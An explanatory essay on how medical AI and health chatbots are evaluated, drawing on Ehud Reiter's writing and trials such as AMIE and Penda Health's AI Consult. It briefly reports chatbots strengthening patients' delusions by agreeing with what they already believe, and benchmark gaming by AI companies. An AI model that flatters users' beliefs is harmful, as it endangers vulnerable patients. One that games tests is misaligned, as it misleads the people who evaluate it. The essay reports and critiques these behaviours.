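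In April 2026, Reiter asked people by email and on social media what they knew about harm to real users. He left out experiments in which people pretend to be ill, because real patients care more about the answers and often have their own ideas about what is wrong. He found three kinds of evidence. The first was reports of single incidents, in medical journals and on websites such as HumanLine, which collects stories of harm from chatbots. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, since most people have never heard of the websites. The second was clinical trials, but he found only one with real patients.

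The third was health records, which Reiter thinks are probably the best way to get representative figures. He describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found harm in 38 patients, fewer than 0.1% of those who used the service. In some cases, a chatbot had strengthened the patient's delusions or mania. The percentage doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because many of the patients may never have used one and others may have used one without telling their doctor. It is also hard to tell from the notes whether a patient would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

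Reiter's view that chatbots are usually safe rests on this limited evidence. He is most concerned about harm to people's mental health. He wants governments to make chatbot companies report safety problems, as makers of medicines and medical devices must in Britain and many other countries. At present, users' complaints go to the companies, which treat them as commercial secrets.

In the same post, Reiter compares chatbots with social media. While reading a book about online health advice, he noticed that the two had similar main problems, misinformation and overuse. He argues that misinformation is inherent in social media because anyone can post almost anything, whereas engineers should be able to make a chatbot more accurate. He thinks people who now get health information from TikTok would probably be safer if they switched to ChatGPT or Gemini.

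This is plausible for misinformation, but he offers no study that compares the two, and some people will use a chatbot in place of a doctor rather than TikTok. The Danish cases also point to a danger that has little to do with wrong medical facts. A chatbot replies to one person at length and may agree with what that person already believes.

### Pretend patients and real ones

The experiment by Bean and colleagues does compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use, although its participants were only pretending to be ill. The team gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3,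 Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge.

| | LLMs alone | People using LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

The people who used LLMs were no better than the controls at choosing what to do, and the controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The LLMs' own performance was also less impressive than it looks from the first row, since they still chose the wrong course of action in over 40% of cases when tested without users.

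In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the LLM needed. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but they mentioned wrong ones too, and participants were poor at choosing between them. Some advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

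When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Tests with simulated patients, which are much cheaper, would therefore have made the chatbots look far more useful than they were. The data are from August to October 2024, so newer models might do better, but better medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much if users still left out symptoms or ignored the right suggestion.

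Reiter praises this study in his 2026 overview as a good example of measuring impact, though he had excluded it from his post on real-world harm a month earlier because the patients weren't real. He adds that such research should ideally involve real patients, and cites the one such trial he had found, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). It tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE gave them a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinic's staff received the conversation and a summary.

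A doctor watched every conversation live and had orders to stop it if the patient became very distressed by the AI, asked to stop or seemed at risk of harm. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but on three occasions the doctor spoke to the patient, once to check for a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek urgent help, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as still to come. That mistake resembles GPT-4's confusion over the old PSA result. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases that the team could follow up, and its first suggestion was right in 55.

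Bean and colleagues had found that one problem was that participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. AMIE dealt with this by leading the interview, asking about whatever was missing, and summarising the information it had gathered so that the patient could correct it. But Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's diagnoses, not whether patients understood them or could decide what to do next, which is where Bean's participants did badly. The Boston patients already had an appointment with someone who could sort out any confusion.

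The trial is also some of the best evidence on whether newer models upset people. In interviews with 20 of the patients, many described AMIE as empathetic and said it made them feel understood. The supervising doctors were more cautious and said it might encourage anxious patients' fears. The trial excluded anyone whose main complaint was mental health, the area where Balloccu's experts found the most unsafe replies and where Reiter sees the most real-world harm. Clinic staff had also ruled out emergencies beforehand.

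A hundred conversations are too few to reveal rare harm. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, 100 in a row would still pass without a stop about one time in 20. A 3% rate is 30 times the rate of harmful output that Reiter calls unacceptable in a medical LLM. The trial also had no control group, so it can't show whether these patients ended up better informed, calmer or healthier than they would have been without AMIE.

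## What must be shown before a medical system is trusted

Unlike the Boston study, Reiter's best-known trial of his own software had control groups, and it showed that the software didn't work. Around 2000, he and his colleagues built a program that wrote personal letters urging smokers to quit, based on their answers to a four-page questionnaire. The team randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to three groups and counted how many had quit after six months. Reiter, Robertson and Osman published the result in 2003 as *Lessons from a Failure*.

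| What the smokers received | Quit after six months |
|---|---|
| Personal letter written by the program | 3.5% |
| Standard letter, the same for everyone | 4.4% |
| Thank-you letter only | 2.6% |

With about 850 people in each group, the gap between the personal and standard letters is about seven people, which could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that personal letters were worse. But the trial found no sign that they were better, which checking the letters for accuracy and style wouldn't have revealed. Long-term follow-up also matters. In *We can learn from the past in AI/Medicine*, a 2024 blog post, Reiter passes on a warning from Tim Bickmore, who has built health apps for 20 years, that users may change their habits at first but go back to the old ones after a while.

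### Why a high score isn't enough

Developers usually test LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases. A score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. Reiter suspected this had happened with the medical exams that ChatGPT passed, and he noticed that some of the studies had used only part of an exam. One team argued that its questions were too new to be in the training data because they dated from 2022, but Reiter thought the data probably included some web pages from that year.

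Some researchers now keep their questions private, but a model can also score well for the wrong reasons. In his 2026 overview, Reiter cites an experiment by Asadi and colleagues in which LLMs got very high scores by picking up clues in the wording, even without the data the questions were about. Reiter also accuses the big AI companies of gaming even the better benchmarks.

A fair exam would still cover only part of a doctor's work. Reiter cites Josh Tamayo-Sarver, a doctor who found that ChatGPT diagnosed well when it had perfect information, which is unrealistic with real patients. An exam would probably also give full marks for "refer to a specialist", but another doctor told Reiter about patients who would have had to wait a year to see the specialist they needed, so the doctor had to look for an alternative.

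Reiter also argues from history. In 1954, Paul Meehl's statistical formulas beat the average doctor at some diagnoses, but doctors never used them widely. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a rule-based program called MYCIN did better than doctors at recommending some drug treatments, but nobody used it to treat patients. In the 2010s, IBM spent billions on medical tools based on its Watson technology and failed, partly because the tools didn't fit the way doctors worked. Researchers then built hundreds of AI models for Covid, but none came into wide use.

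A reader of the 2024 post suggested that this is because doctors mostly need to know what to do next, and the diagnosis is only a step towards that. He added that MYCIN would have given a most likely diagnosis even for a problem outside medicine, such as his broken dishwasher.

This history shows that doctors may ignore a system that outperforms them in tests, but not that the system would have failed their patients. Meehl's formulas might have done a lot of good if doctors had used them, and hospitals in the 1970s had few computers to run MYCIN on.

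### Measuring what changes

In the 2024 post, Reiter wants a diagnostic system to be useful in real clinics, to work in many hospitals, and to give a better return than other ways of spending the money. He had already argued in *We should evaluate real-world impact!* (2023) that people who expect LLMs to revolutionise the world should back this up with experiments. He made the full case in a 2025 paper of nearly the same name in *Computational Linguistics*. For that paper, he surveyed the ACL Anthology, his field's main archive, and estimated that perhaps 0.1% of its papers measured real-world impact. Most of those papers covered it sketchily and concentrated on automatic scores.

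Reiter uses "impact evaluation" to mean measuring what changes for real users, such as their health, the time a task takes or its cost. He accepts several kinds of study. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people to get the system or not. An A/B test does much the same with two versions of a live product. A before-and-after study compares results before and after a system is introduced, and an observational study examines ordinary use without assigning people to groups.

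The cheaper study designs are easier to misread. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added rule-based reminders to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months. But Penda was making other efforts to improve care at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the reminders contributed. Clinics that made only the other changes would have provided a comparison. The rise in guideline-following also doesn't show that patients became healthier.

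### One harmful answer in a thousand

Reiter considers it unacceptable for a medical system to produce harmful outputs 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a million consultations with one output each would include 1,000 harmful outputs. An average score would hide them, because 99.9% looks excellent. Reiter therefore wants evaluators to look at worst-case performance, or how bad the most harmful outputs are. He says this requires searching for unusual cases that a representative sample would miss, and almost certainly monitoring systems in use.

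Even measuring such a rate takes a lot of work. If a system produces harmful output in 0.1% of cases, a test on 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of finding none. A team would need about 3,000 cases with no harmful output to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. For a rate below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000, and an expert would have to check every one.

Reiter doesn't say what rate he would accept, or how serious the harm has to be. His standard also leaves out what would happen without the system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system harms 1,000 people in a million and the care it would replace harms 3,000. Rejecting the system because of its 0.1% rate would harm 2,000 more people.

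Reiter makes this kind of comparison himself when he judges chatbots against TikTok. He could reply that a hospital can refuse software, whereas people will use ChatGPT whether or not anyone approves. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from the hospital's supplier, but not to reject a product that would leave patients safer.

Reiter's favourite kind of evidence, the controlled trial, is also comparative, because it measures whether people do better with a system than without it. The 0.1% figure is more useful as a warning against trusting averages than as a cut-off.

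### Scribes and paperwork

Of the tools for clinicians, Reiter is most hopeful about medical scribes and other administrative tools. In 2025 he judged that scribes were probably clinicians' most common use of AI. He cited Chatterji and colleagues, who found that people in healthcare jobs used ChatGPT mostly for documenting and recording information. In Scotland, he knew of no AI tool that hospitals used across the whole health service in 2024. As far as he could tell, the most widely used medical AI system there was Heidi, a scribe mainly for GPs. This is a rough picture, based partly on a presentation he attended.

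Reiter thinks that using AI for paperwork raises fewer safety issues than using it for diagnosis, and that the benefits are easier to measure. A hospital can time how long doctors take to write reports, but it needs at least five years to find out whether a system improves five-year survival.

Reiter co-wrote *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, for which Knoll and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians and then tried a scribe for three weeks in a live telehealth practice. They found five ways of taking notes. For example, some doctors type during the consultation, while others write everything up afterwards. Reiter concludes that clinicians probably need a range of scribes.

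He says he has also seen disappointing returns on administrative AI, but can't give details. One possible reason appears in a comment under his 2025 post by Keith Trnka, who led machine learning at an American telehealth company. Trnka wrote that clinicians there were very sensitive about the wording of their notes because lawyers could use them in malpractice cases. Doctors who rewrite every AI draft because of this concern may save no time.

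Researchers have found missing facts and invented examinations in scribes' notes, so Reiter's point about safety holds only if the clinician really checks the draft. Scribes are clearly in demand, but that doesn't show how much they help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot trial in Japan in which notes drafted with an LLM were better than those that clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. That is encouraging, but by Reiter's standard the case for scribes still needs larger trials that measure time and money.

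### Systems that beat doctors at diagnosis

Reiter is much less keen on clinical decision support, software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. In 2025, he saw no widespread use of it and argued that it doesn't address a major "pain point" for clinicians. In *How AI can help reform UK NHS*, he writes that he has never seen anyone name better hospital diagnosis as a priority for a health service. Trnka came to a similar view after working with clinicians, who usually found diagnosis quick and easy once they had the facts. Trnka thought a reliable list of each patient's medicines would do more good. But he also said friends in the industry often brought up OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' medical questions, so the distinction between looking something up and getting decision support may already be getting less clear.

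The strongest challenge to Reiter on accuracy comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that requests information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Microsoft announced the system's results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

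| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This deals with part of Reiter's complaint about exams, because MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask. The emergency cases also show that its advantage isn't limited to rare diseases. But nobody had to get a clear story from a confused or frightened patient, and the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they might normally consult. The journal had also published the complex cases, so some of them could have been in the models' training data. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

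In another study in *Science*, which used records of real emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 model did better than physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that o1 gave a second opinion on possible diagnoses and didn't make decisions in real time or manage patients.

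In 2023, Reiter said he was still waiting for solid experimental confirmation that ChatGPT could diagnose well even with perfect information. Two studies now provide that confirmation for current systems. The results don't contradict his view that ChatGPT can't replace doctors, since neither study tested the rest of a doctor's job. They also don't show that doctors would use these systems or that patients would benefit.

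### Decision support with real patients

Penda's clinics provide much better evidence on both points. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, treat most of the patients. Penda's first LLM tool gave advice when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, ran in the background and used GPT-4o to check each part of the record when an officer finished it. It then showed a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore a yellow signal but had to open a red one before continuing. With this design, Penda tackled the problem Watson had with fitting into doctors' work.

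Korom's team, which included staff from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Judging by the study's other figures, officers without it made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. Whatever the priorities of Britain's health service, wrong decisions were clearly a major problem in these clinics, so Reiter's claim about pain points doesn't apply everywhere. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

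Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, randomly assigning 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the team estimated fewer failures with the tool, with a likely range from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

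The officers' records improved more clearly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the increase was almost the same for treatment plans. But the experts were judging what officers had written down, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. Some patients probably did benefit. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The trial found no difference in patients' satisfaction or in correct antibiotic use.

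Reiter warns about this gap. A study that measured only the quality of the records would have reported a success, and only the follow-up of patients showed how uncertain the benefit was. Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Marcus reports in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?* that the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is usually fairly optimistic about medical AI, found very little evidence that LLMs improve health outcomes.

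The trial's results on adoption were mixed, because the tool fit into the working day but the officers often didn't fully follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 cases, and most of these must have involved good advice that the officers didn't fully follow.

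The trial's cost results are more favourable to AI than Reiter might have expected. He had suggested that poor countries may get more from simpler measures, citing Babylon, which over time talked less about AI in its Rwandan service and more about connecting villagers with health workers elsewhere. AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient in LLM fees, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The fees don't include the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

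AI Consult would fail Reiter's 0.1% standard. The experts rated 11 of the 1,000 red alerts (1.1%) as unsafe and inappropriate. In Korom's study, between 35% and 45% of visits in the AI group produced a red alert. If the same was true in the trial, about 0.4% to 0.5% of visits included unsafe advice. Independent reviewers nevertheless found that none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths resulted from the tool. Officers could reject bad advice, and they made many mistakes on their own, so the fairer test is whether patients came to more harm with AI Consult than without it.

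The trial was too small to settle that for rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 100,000 would take more than two years. Penda would probably have replaced GPT-4o by then, so the result would apply to a model its clinics no longer used. Monitoring after release, which Reiter also asks for, would at least provide evidence about the model in use.
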